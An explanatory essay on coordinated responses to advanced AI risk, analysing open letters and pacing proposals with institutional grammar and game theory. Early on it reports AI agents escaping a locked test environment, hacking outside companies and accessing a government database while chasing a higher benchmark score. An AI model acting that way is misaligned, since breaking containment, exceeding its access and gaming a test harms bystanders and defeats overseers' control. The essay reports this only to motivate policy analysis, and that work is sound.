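# Specifying a coordinated response to advanced AI risk: duties, responsible actors, checks and enforcement

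## What calls for a coordinated response ask for

Advanced AI risk is the chance that the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, cause harm on a very large scale. It takes roughly three forms. In misuse, a person uses a system to launch a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In an accident, a system does damage that neither its maker nor its user wanted. In a loss of human control, people can no longer correct a system or switch it off.

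One event can belong under more than one of these headings. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The victims had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. States can be in the same position. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

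A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though laws differ on where to draw the line. Such a company can make its own systems safer but not those of its rivals, who may overtake it while it tests. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does better by withholding effort and restraint on safety, or by waiting for others to act first, even though all would do better if all acted. It encourages free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint or spending without contributing. If four labs slowed down and a fifth did not, the fifth would get both the safer world and the commercial lead. Countries face the same temptation to free ride on one another.

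A lab can stop alone for a while. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. But a lab cannot slow the whole field that way. Slowing the field requires a coordinated response, in which several kinds of actor take on linked duties to reduce a shared risk, each expecting the others to act too. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and later the labs' own staff have published repeated calls for something like this.

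### A pause, a sentence and a programme

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter. Its signers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, later accurately described the letter in its newsletter as a call for a specific policy on a clear time frame. The six months ended in September 2023, and no major lab had paused.

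That May the Center for AI Safety had also published a much shorter document, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It names no actor, action or date, and the centre never intended it to. The centre wanted to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. Discussion has since opened up, though nobody can say how much of the change is due to the statement. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it.

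The fullest list of demands came in May 2024, when Bengio and 24 co-authors, Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kahneman among them, published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science. One of them, Philip Torr, told the University of Oxford, in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, that it was time to go "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". They asked governments for four things:

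- expert oversight bodies with far more money (the US AI Safety Institute had $10 million a year, the Food and Drug Administration $6.7 billion)
- compulsory risk assessments with enforceable consequences
- a duty on developers to demonstrate that their systems cannot cause harm
- safety standards that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and relax if progress slows

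For exceptionally capable future systems they wanted governments ready to license development and, if need be, to halt it.

Some of this has happened. At the Seoul summit that same week, leading developers pledged to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. The pledge was voluntary, and the paper had just argued against relying on voluntary measures. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI safety laws. The federal government has also held models back, but hardly in the way the paper recommends. In mid-2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described two months of such restrictions "with few rules or transparency".

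### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the only one of these texts with a calendar deadline. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They use "red line" to mean a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signers urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to have it operational "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by then. By mid-2026, over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent figures had signed, including 15 Nobel and Turing laureates and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

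The call does not specify which lines to draw. The organisers give examples, which would prohibit AI authority over nuclear launches, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, systems that replicate themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately. They do not endorse any specific example, and they leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They say enforcement would likely combine a treaty, national regulators that issue licences and impose penalties, and a verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

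The call is for a working agreement by the end of 2026. However, the route its organisers suggest would by then produce only a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement by willing states launching them, with the treaty to come later.

In December 2026, governments have not reached the agreement, and with only weeks left they will almost certainly miss the deadline. They have still taken some steps. *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (Arete News, 2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, backed common safety limits and independent verification in September. Later that month, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned at the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His position is a large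 obstacle because most of the leading developers are American.

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which President Emmanuel Macron announced on 9 November, comes closest to the organisers' ministerial statement. In the text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed first, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*; Britain and Japan took part in the talks but were not among those six. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Developers who sign undertake to disclose known risks and to provide ways of interrupting their models. The commitments cover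 evaluation and disclosure but include no list of prohibitions. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, which helps to run the Red Lines campaign, found that the Paris Call lacks effective enforcement.

Two more meetings that month set timelines that run past the deadline. On 21 November, states at UN talks in Geneva agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's own examples, without committing to binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained to the Los Angeles Times, in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), that states had settled for talk "for the 14th year". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral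 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The request he read out, quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, was milder and asked states "to begin discussions". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, on the same day as the Red Lines deadline.

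### A prohibition, then a request for brakes

In October 2025, a month after the Red Lines launch, the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, this one about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual work. The signers call for a prohibition on developing it that lasts until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Over 50,000 people soon signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right. In polling the institute released with the letter, about two in three US adults said that nobody should build superintelligence at least until it is proven safe.

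The policy analyst Dean Ball immediately objected that the letter gave no detail on how a moratorium would work. The American government opposes restraining AI. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Donald Trump, who now calls AI "super intelligence", promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

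*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement signed by employees of AI companies. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, with or without a full pause. The statement appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack, with 1,134 signatures. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 by 2 August. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an early estimate that the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

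The employees ask only that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would be needed to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. They set no date and do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers he had spoken to want the ability to pause rather than a pause itself.

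The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected the main complaints, which came from several sides. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves, which is the collective action problem again, this time between countries. Steven Sinofsky, formerly of Microsoft, denied that the companies had such a problem: "They could just stop." Others suspected incumbents of wanting to shut out competitors. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the text far too soft, arguing that the authorities would close a bridge if engineers disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse.

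The US government has since agreed a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents and set up a Super Intelligence Force. The force's head, Jay Clayton, is to draw up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Both measures deal with harm once it appears, and neither is a tool for pacing AI development. Amodei has made the case for pacing again in two essays, and in September Trump had a group of executives sign an agreement that amounts mainly to self-regulation.

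Within six weeks of the companies' employees asking a government to act, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), dated 3 September, Alex Bores, Andrew Gounardes and three colleagues called on the labs to immediately negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. They wrote that government was likely to be too slow.

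### What kind of thing each call is

| Call | What it puts forward | Who should act | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | A temporary halt | All AI labs, failing them governments | At once, for at least six months |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | A danger | Nobody named | No date |
| Science paper (May 2024) | A programme of regulation | Governments and companies | As capabilities reach milestones |
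| Red Lines call (September 2025) | A goal: an agreement with its content still open | Governments | End of 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | A prohibition | Nobody named | No date; two conditions for lifting it |
| Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) | A tool to be built | The US government | No date |

The calls differ in kind, so support for one is poor evidence of support for another. Ball, who found the superintelligence statement short on method, had joined OpenAI by July 2026 and signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He explained that he did not know whether slowing AI development would ever be necessary, but that there had to be a plan for how to do it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed both *Pacing the Frontier* and the Red Lines call. A minister cannot conclude from the total number of signatures that experts want a pause or a treaty, because the signatories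 endorsed different proposals.

### The six components

Somebody has to settle six things before any of these calls can become a working arrangement. They come in a rough order, because an inspector cannot check an act that nobody has defined. Fire safety in a block of flats involves all six.

1. Who bears the duty. The building manager has to service the fire alarm; "everyone in the building" does not.
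2. The act required, with its trigger and its end. The trigger is the observable condition that brings a duty into force, such as a test result or an amount of computing power in the case of AI. In the flats it is the sound of the alarm: everybody leaves, and stays out until the fire brigade gives the all-clear.
3. The check. An inspector tests the alarm every year and signs a log in the hallway, so the residents need not take the manager's word for it.
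4. The consequence of a breach. A manager who skips the inspection gets a warning, then a fine, then loses the contract.
5. The terms of participation. The owners will pay for a new fire escape once two-thirds of them have signed, and anyone who buys a flat later takes on the seller's share.
6. The response to an incident. A notice by the lift lists who calls the fire brigade, who helps the neighbour in the wheelchair and where everybody meets.

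## How to test whether a call is specific enough to act on

A reader can find out how many of these six things a call settles by breaking its main sentence into parts. *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, gives a method for doing this with any sentence meant to govern conduct. The method works on open letters as well as statutes.

Ostrom (2005) published a revised version in her book *Understanding Institutional Diversity*. One of the examples is a village rule against letting animals trample the irrigation channels, with a fine for owners who do. The rule fills five slots:

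1. Attributes: whom the sentence addresses. Here it is all villagers.
2. Deontic: whether they must, may or must not do something. Here they must not.
3. Aim: the act or outcome in question, which is animals trampling the channels.
4. Conditions: when and where the sentence applies. The village rule states none.
5. Or else: the consequence that the community has set for a breach, in this case the fine.

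A sentence that fills all five slots is a rule. Removing the fine turns it into a norm. Villagers still know that they must keep their animals off the channels, but they face only guilt and their neighbours' disapproval if they don't. Removing the "must not" as well turns it into a shared strategy. Villagers then have no obligation to keep their animals off the channels, but do so because it is sensible and they expect the others to do the same.

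Leaving out the actor or the conditions matters less than leaving out the deontic or the "or else", because only the first two have defaults. A sentence that names nobody applies to everyone in the group, and a sentence without conditions applies at all times and places.

For the last slot, the consequence for a breach, Ostrom requires more than a written threat. A collective decision must have set the consequence, another rule or norm must allow a particular person to impose it, and somebody must have the job of watching for breaches. A group of companies could meet all three requirements without a government.

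### What each slot is worth

Ostrom uses a simple game to show what changes when a slot is empty. Suppose two AI labs can each test a model carefully or rush it out. If both test, each gets a payoff of c. If both rush, each gets d. If only one rushes, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Since 1 > c > d > 0, a lab whose rival is testing gains 1 − c by rushing.

- Under a shared strategy, only the future restrains the labs. If each will rush for good once the other has rushed, testing pays as long as t(c − d) is greater than 1 − c, where t is the number of later rounds they expect.
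- A norm adds the pride of keeping it and the shame of breaking it. In a single round, the two together have to exceed 1 − c.
- A rule adds the fine, which counts only if somebody detects the breach and somebody imposes the penalty.

If c = 0.6 and d = 0.2, a lab gains 0.4 by rushing. A fine of 1 that the lab expects to pay one time in ten offsets only 0.1 of that gain, so pride and shame would have to offset the other 0.3.

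Norms, which state no "or else", can still influence what people do. Watkins and Westphal (2015), in *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements*, interviewed 76 people who make decisions about restoring oak woodland around Chicago, and found that norms were common and weighed heavily with them. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a later paper with nearly the same title as Crawford and Ostrom's, questions the boundary between norms and rules, arguing that some "or else" stands behind almost every such statement apart from routine. A lab that broke a public promise might well lose staff and customers. But people can only punish a broken promise if they can tell it was broken, so a norm needs a clear aim even more than a rule does.

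### Three sentences, coded

The table codes the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, the demand in the Red Lines call, and one duty, an annual independent audit, from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally bill SB 315), which became law in July 2026. The California and New York laws have no equivalent requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden.

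| Slot | *Pacing the Frontier* | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Illinois General Assembly, audit duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | The US government | Governments; by default, all of them | Developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had group revenue above $500 million the year before |
| Deontic | Empty ("request") | Empty ("urge") | Must ("shall") |
| Aim | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Reach an international agreement on red lines, operational and with robust enforcement | Hire a third party to audit compliance with the Act's safety framework section |
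| Conditions | None stated | By the end of 2026 | Every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later |
| Or else | Empty | Empty | A civil penalty |

Only the Illinois sentence is a rule, and a hasty reader could miss even that because the audit duty is in section 10 of the Act and the penalty is in section 25. Watkins and Westphal describe an earlier study of two American laws in which most statements came out as norms, because the coders counted a sanction only where the text stated it explicitly. It helps to read the whole document before leaving the last slot empty.

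The Illinois penalty meets Ostrom's requirements, though it barely meets the one for monitoring. The legislature set the penalty, and the Act allows only the state's attorney general to sue for it. A developer must send a redacted copy of the audit report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 30 days of receiving it. An official could compare the reports received with the agency's published list of registered large developers to see who is missing, but the Act does not expressly require anyone to do so. The penalty for breaching the audit duty applies to developers that skip the audit, and a developer that gets a bad report has still complied. Breaking its own safety framework is a separate offence.

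The Red Lines text says governments "must act decisively", but no one could ever prove that a government had failed to do that. People could check whether governments reached an agreement by the end of 2026, but for that the text uses only "urge". Its "robust enforcement mechanisms" would punish whoever crossed a red line once an agreement existed, but governments face no penalty if 2026 ends without one.

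*Pacing the Frontier* has a different gap. It fills the aim slot, but a government could send one official to one conference and claim to have supported an international effort. The grammar's main weakness for this purpose is that it has no slot for whether anyone can measure the act. The remedy is to ask also what would show that the addressee had failed. In Illinois it would be a missing audit report, and for the Red Lines call it would be the absence of an agreement on 1 January 2027. *Pacing the Frontier* offers no obvious answer.

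Both calls fill as many slots as a shared strategy does. But participants already follow a shared strategy, and the governments addressed have not taken up either request, so both calls are only proposals. A generous coder could read "urge" as "should", which counts as a kind of "must" in the grammar, and so classify the Red Lines demand as a proposed norm.

The slots cover four of the six components: the bearer of the duty, the act with its trigger, the consequence, and the check, which comes from Ostrom's requirement that someone watch for violations. The terms of participation and the response to an incident need separate sentences, so a call that contains one good rule can still fall far short of a working arrangement.

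### The case against unspecific calls

An unspecific call is not necessarily a bad one. Its organisers may have left out the details on purpose, and people disagree about whether that is wise.

Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known argument against relying on broad principles in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, at least 84 initiatives had published high-level principles for AI, and these had converged on something close to the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that broad principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, owe a duty to the patient and have a long professional history. They also have tested methods for turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies hold them to account. He argued that AI development had none of these. He concluded that agreement on principles would not by itself change what developers did,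 and that it hid deep political and moral disagreement.

The first premise still looks right. The second is a little out of date, because a few American states and the European Union now impose some legal duties on developers. The argument is strongest against principles that companies offer in place of accountability, and weaker against *Pacing the Frontier* and the Red Lines call, whose signers are asking governments to build some of the mechanisms that Mittelstadt found missing.

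Economists have a more general objection. They use "cheap talk" for messages that take no money or effort to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. The listener learns nothing from such a message if the sender would want it believed whatever the sender intended to do. A lab would like its rivals to slow down whether it plans to slow down too or to race past them. Either way, it has a reason to endorse a statement about pacing, so its rivals can't tell from the endorsement which it plans to do.

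The argument requires both that signing is free and that everyone would sign regardless, but neither is always true. An employee who publicly contradicts an employer takes a risk, although the risk was small at Anthropic and OpenAI, which endorsed the statement themselves. People are also less calculating than the theory assumes. Ostrom points out that its prediction of zero contributions fails in many social dilemmas. David Sally's 1995 review of more than three decades of experiments found that letting players talk beforehand greatly increased cooperation, even when nothing they said was binding. But players in such experiments usually discuss a defined choice with known payoffs, so the finding is rather poor evidence that vague talk helps.

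### The case for them

Defenders of broad texts often cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a 1995 article he described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on something without agreeing on the reasons for it. In his typical case, people agree on a concrete result, as when two judges with different theories of justice agree that an employer must reinstate a worker. He also recognised the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle such as free speech but disagree about what it requires. A constitution can contain such principles because courts will later apply them.

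*Pacing the Frontier* is closer to Sunstein's typical case, since its signers back one act for different reasons. thezvi, who supports the statement, collected comments from people who signed it. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both can consistently want the tools to exist. The Red Lines call is abstract in the way a constitution is, since its signers agree that there should be lines but have not agreed where, and they have no court to decide for them.

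Nate Soares went through *Pacing the Frontier* clause by clause and objected to its vague wording. The letter says that society may need time to "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that readers would think of models breaking out of test environments, while many signers meant machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but thought this was the right choice because people could then sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Fortune (2026) called the letter "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that its drafters might have had the regulatory climate in mind.

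thezvi seems to have the better of this as far as the request goes. Whether the danger is a hacking spree or extinction, the requested act is the same. Soares has a point about what happens next, though. A government that believes it is dealing with hacking will build smaller tools than one that believes it is dealing with extinction, and it will stop sooner.

Political scientist Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) gives another reason to publish a broad text. It examines situations in which each person will act only if enough others do. Everyone then has to know that the others agree, know that the others know it, and so on, which theorists call common knowledge. Public ceremonies and advertisements watched by millions create it, and a list of signatures can too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave almost exactly this reason for signing *Pacing the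 Frontier*. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and added that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Chwe's argument depends on people being willing to act once they are sure that others will. If a lab would rather race even when all its rivals had slowed down, common knowledge won't change what it does. A call also creates common knowledge only of what its text says. Everyone in the industry now knows that more than a thousand colleagues think tools for pacing may be needed, but not whether any of their employers would use them.

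In response to criticism that the Red Lines call is vague, its organisers say that the call is a first step and that choosing the lines is the second. They deny that it is generic, since it asks for an international agreement, for prohibitions rather than more testing, and for enforcement. They argue that an exact threshold can be somewhat arbitrary, as when aviation and nuclear regulators set a tolerable yearly chance of disaster, and that having a number matters more than which number it is. The treaty itself would not need that detail, they say, because a technical body could translate each line into tests and revise them as the science changed. They left the word "extinction" out of the call because it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing.

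Much of this is reasonable. Treaties do delegate technical detail, and a body that can update its tests is probably better than a treaty with 2026's tests written into it. The aviation comparison is weaker, because aviation regulators had already agreed that they were trying to prevent crashes. Governments that sign up to "red lines" have not yet agreed whether they are trying to prevent a robot that chooses its own targets or the development of superintelligence, and no technical body can settle that for them. They also don't have many drafts to choose from. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that predates the state laws, found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

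### Framework first, protocol later

Diplomats have a standard way of moving from vague commitments to specific ones. States first adopt a framework convention, which sets out a shared aim, commits them to cooperate on research, and creates a regular meeting of the parties. They then negotiate protocols, each a separate treaty with its own obligations and ratification. A state can join the framework without accepting any protocol, which keeps the initial commitment small and brings reluctant states into the negotiations.

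The ozone treaties are the standard example of success. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, the parties committed to taking "appropriate measures" against human activities that damage the ozone layer, according to their means and capabilities. In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, this is a norm with a very vague aim. It did not require anyone to produce less of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in spray cans and refrigerators. Governments had tried and failed to agree on controls. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict CFCs in aerosols, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity.

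The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and filled all five slots. It required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Its "or else" was a set of restrictions on trade with states that stayed outside. The parties later tightened the cuts into a complete phase-out.

Forests, by contrast, still have no global treaty. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, several rich countries wanted a forest convention, but Malaysia, India and others refused because they regarded their forests as a national resource to use as they saw fit. The summit instead produced a set of Forest Principles, officially titled a "non-legally binding authoritative statement". A series of UN forums discussed a convention for years afterwards, but the forest instrument that the General Assembly adopted in 2007 also had "non-legally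 binding" in its title.

Vagueness covered a real disagreement in both cases, so disagreement does not explain the difference. The drafting explains part of it. The governments at Vienna listed the suspect chemicals in an annex and adopted a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to reopen talks on CFCs, aiming for a protocol in 1987. The Forest Principles came with no comparable schedule for negotiating binding limits. Circumstances also mattered, perhaps more. Two months after the Vienna signing, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Only a limited number of companies made CFCs, and the American producers came to support international limits in 1986, while no discovery made clearing forest less profitable.

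Climate policy shows that a framework convention can secure further negotiations but cannot make states want the result. The 1992 framework convention led to a binding protocol at Kyoto in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol and Canada later withdrew from it.

Even the successful effort to protect the ozone layer was slow by the standards of AI. Almost four years passed between the signing of the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol's entry into force in January 1989, about as long as GPT-4 has been available.

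### When vagueness helps

The cases and arguments suggest that, as a rule of thumb, vagueness helps when the signers agree on the next act and differ only about their reasons. It can also help when they leave the act open but specify who will decide it, by what date and with what evidence, as the governments at Vienna largely did. Vagueness hides disagreement when the signers want different acts and nothing in the text requires them to choose one.

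A reader can apply the rule by separately asking two signers who are known to disagree what the addressee would have to do, or leave undone, to fail. For *Pacing the Frontier*, the employee who opposes stopping and the one who can imagine an indefinite ban would probably both answer that the government fails if it puts no money or diplomacy into the tools. The text conceals little disagreement between them for now, but they will disagree once the tools exist and somebody proposes using them. Two signers of the Red Lines call would agree that having no treaty is a failure. They could easily disagree about whether a treaty fails if it kept AI away from nuclear launches but did not restrict superintelligence, and the call does not name a body to decide.

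## Working out which collective action problem has to be solved

A drafter has to work out what is stopping the parties from acting before choosing a remedy. Suppose every frontier developer promised to slow down if the others did, and let inspectors check. That might be enough if the developers want to slow down and are held back only by doubts about each other. If each would rather race while the others slowed down, inspectors would only document the breaches, and the arrangement would need penalties too.

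### Group size and side benefits

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that even when self-interested people share an interest, they will leave the work of advancing it to others unless the group is small or something rewards or compels each of them individually.

Group size matters because it changes each member's share of the benefit. Suppose a shared testing centre costs $10 million and is worth $30 million to the industry. With two equal companies, each gains $15 million, so either would pay for the whole centre if it had to. With ten, each gains only $3 million, so none would pay for it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out another advantage of pairs, which is that if two parties can agree to act together or not at all, neither can generally free-ride on the other.

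Larger groups need what Olson called selective incentives, which are benefits or penalties that depend on whether a member contributed. Insurance that a trade union offers only to its members is one example. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes selective incentives for AI, under which companies that filed good emergency plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts.

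Only a handful of companies train frontier models. On Olson's account, a group this small is more likely to share the cost of something all its members want, such as the testing centre. But when contributing means letting a rival get ahead, two companies can find it as hard to cooperate as twenty would.

### Two developers, four outcomes

Take two developers, A and B, who can each pace or race. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

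| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 4 each if both had paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as was the earlier game in which two labs chose between testing a model and rushing it out.

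Now suppose the payoff from racing alone is only 3, perhaps because the lone racer would have to live with a system it had not tested properly. A should still race if B races, but if B paces, A now does better by pacing too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. This is an assurance game, also called the stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together, but may each chase a hare if they doubt that the others will stay at their posts.

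A developer in an assurance game can race even if it wants everyone to pace. If developer A thinks developer B will pace with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from pacing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Pacing is better only when p is more than two-thirds. At 60% confidence, A expects 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so it races.

Anything that raises A's confidence above two-thirds solves this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence is enough, and A would only learn from a hotline or a visit from B's engineers that it was safe to cheat.

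### Adding penalties and repetition

The payoff for racing alone is now 5 again, but anyone who races faces an expected penalty, equal to the penalty's size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. An expected penalty above 1 brings the payoff for racing alone below 4, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. An expected penalty above 2 also brings the payoff for racing against a racer below 0, so pacing is best whatever the other developer does.

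When the penalty is between 1 and 2, a larger penalty reduces the confidence A needs in B. The required confidence is 2 minus the penalty, so A must be more than 90% sure of B if the penalty is 1.1, and more than 50% sure if it is 1.5. A government that can't impose a penalty large enough to make A's confidence in B irrelevant can still impose one that makes inspections useful. Whether real fines are close to the value of winning is a separate question.

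Repetition can partly replace a penalty, as it did in the game of testing and rushing. Suppose again that each developer paces until the other races, then races for good. A developer that breaks the arrangement gains 1 at once (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). If each round carries a weight w relative to the one before it, the later losses add up to 2w/(1 − w). This is at least 1 when w is at least one-third, so pacing can then hold without a fine. If a breach stays hidden for one extra round, w must be at least about 0.58, so slow detection makes cooperation considerably harder.

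The weight a developer gives to future payoffs reflects its patience and its belief that there will be a next round. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that very rapid progress would make the race more like a one-off game. A lab that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little reason to fear retaliation. They also note that AI may turn out to be a perpetual race, in which case future payoffs would continue to matter.

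Racing in every round remains a stable outcome even when developers put a lot of weight on the future. If w is one-half, a developer choosing between conditional pacing and permanent racing should again choose conditional pacing only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival has done so. Askell and colleagues mention in a footnote that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like a stag hunt's. Repetition therefore makes agreement possible, but the parties still have to reassure each other.

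### Five factors that companies and governments can change

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate, meaning to maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else. Each factor corresponds to a number in the worked example. In the table below, the third column starts from the assurance game, where the required confidence is two-thirds, and the last column starts from the dilemma.

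| Factor | What it changes | Confidence needed after a one-point improvement | Can it turn the dilemma into an assurance game alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The probability that the other paces | Still two-thirds, but within easier reach | No |
| Shared upside | Raises the 4 for pacing together | One-half | Yes, if the payoff rises by more than 1 |
| Low exposure | Raises the 0 for pacing alone | One-half | No |
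| Low advantage | Lowers the payoff for racing alone | One-half | Yes, if the payoff falls by more than 1 |
| Shared downside | Lowers the 2 for racing together | One-half | No |

In an assurance game, drafters can pick whichever factor is easiest to change. In a prisoner's dilemma, they have to make pacing together more valuable, with help from customers who pay more for safe products, or make racing alone less valuable, with help from legal liability for harm.

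Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made failures expensive for the companies. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Some legislatures have since imposed duties on developers, but those three difficulties remain.

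### Weakest links and best shots

The two-developer game leaves out how the parties' efforts combine. Economists traditionally added efforts together, as with cuts in pollution. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. Everyone gets the level that the smallest contributor provides under a weakest-link rule, and the level that the largest contributor provides under a best-shot rule.

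AI safety has examples of both. If five labs hold equally dangerous models and a thief needs to steal only one, everyone's safety depends on the worst-guarded lab. But if one lab finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems and publishes it, the others can use the method without repeating the work.

Parties should be least tempted to free ride on weakest-link goods, because a party that slacks lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. They should be most tempted with best-shot goods, because a party loses nothing by waiting if someone else provides the good. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with players who moved in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it.

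A weak temptation to free ride doesn't guarantee a good result. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that weakest-link goods have several equilibria, or outcomes that nobody can improve on by changing course alone, even when the players start out alike. No lab wants to spend more on guards than the weakest lab will, so each lab's spending depends on what it expects the others to spend. This is close to an assurance problem, and the natural remedies are a common minimum standard and help for the lab furthest below it. For a best-shot good, it makes more sense to share the cost of paying one or two capable teams and require them to publish.

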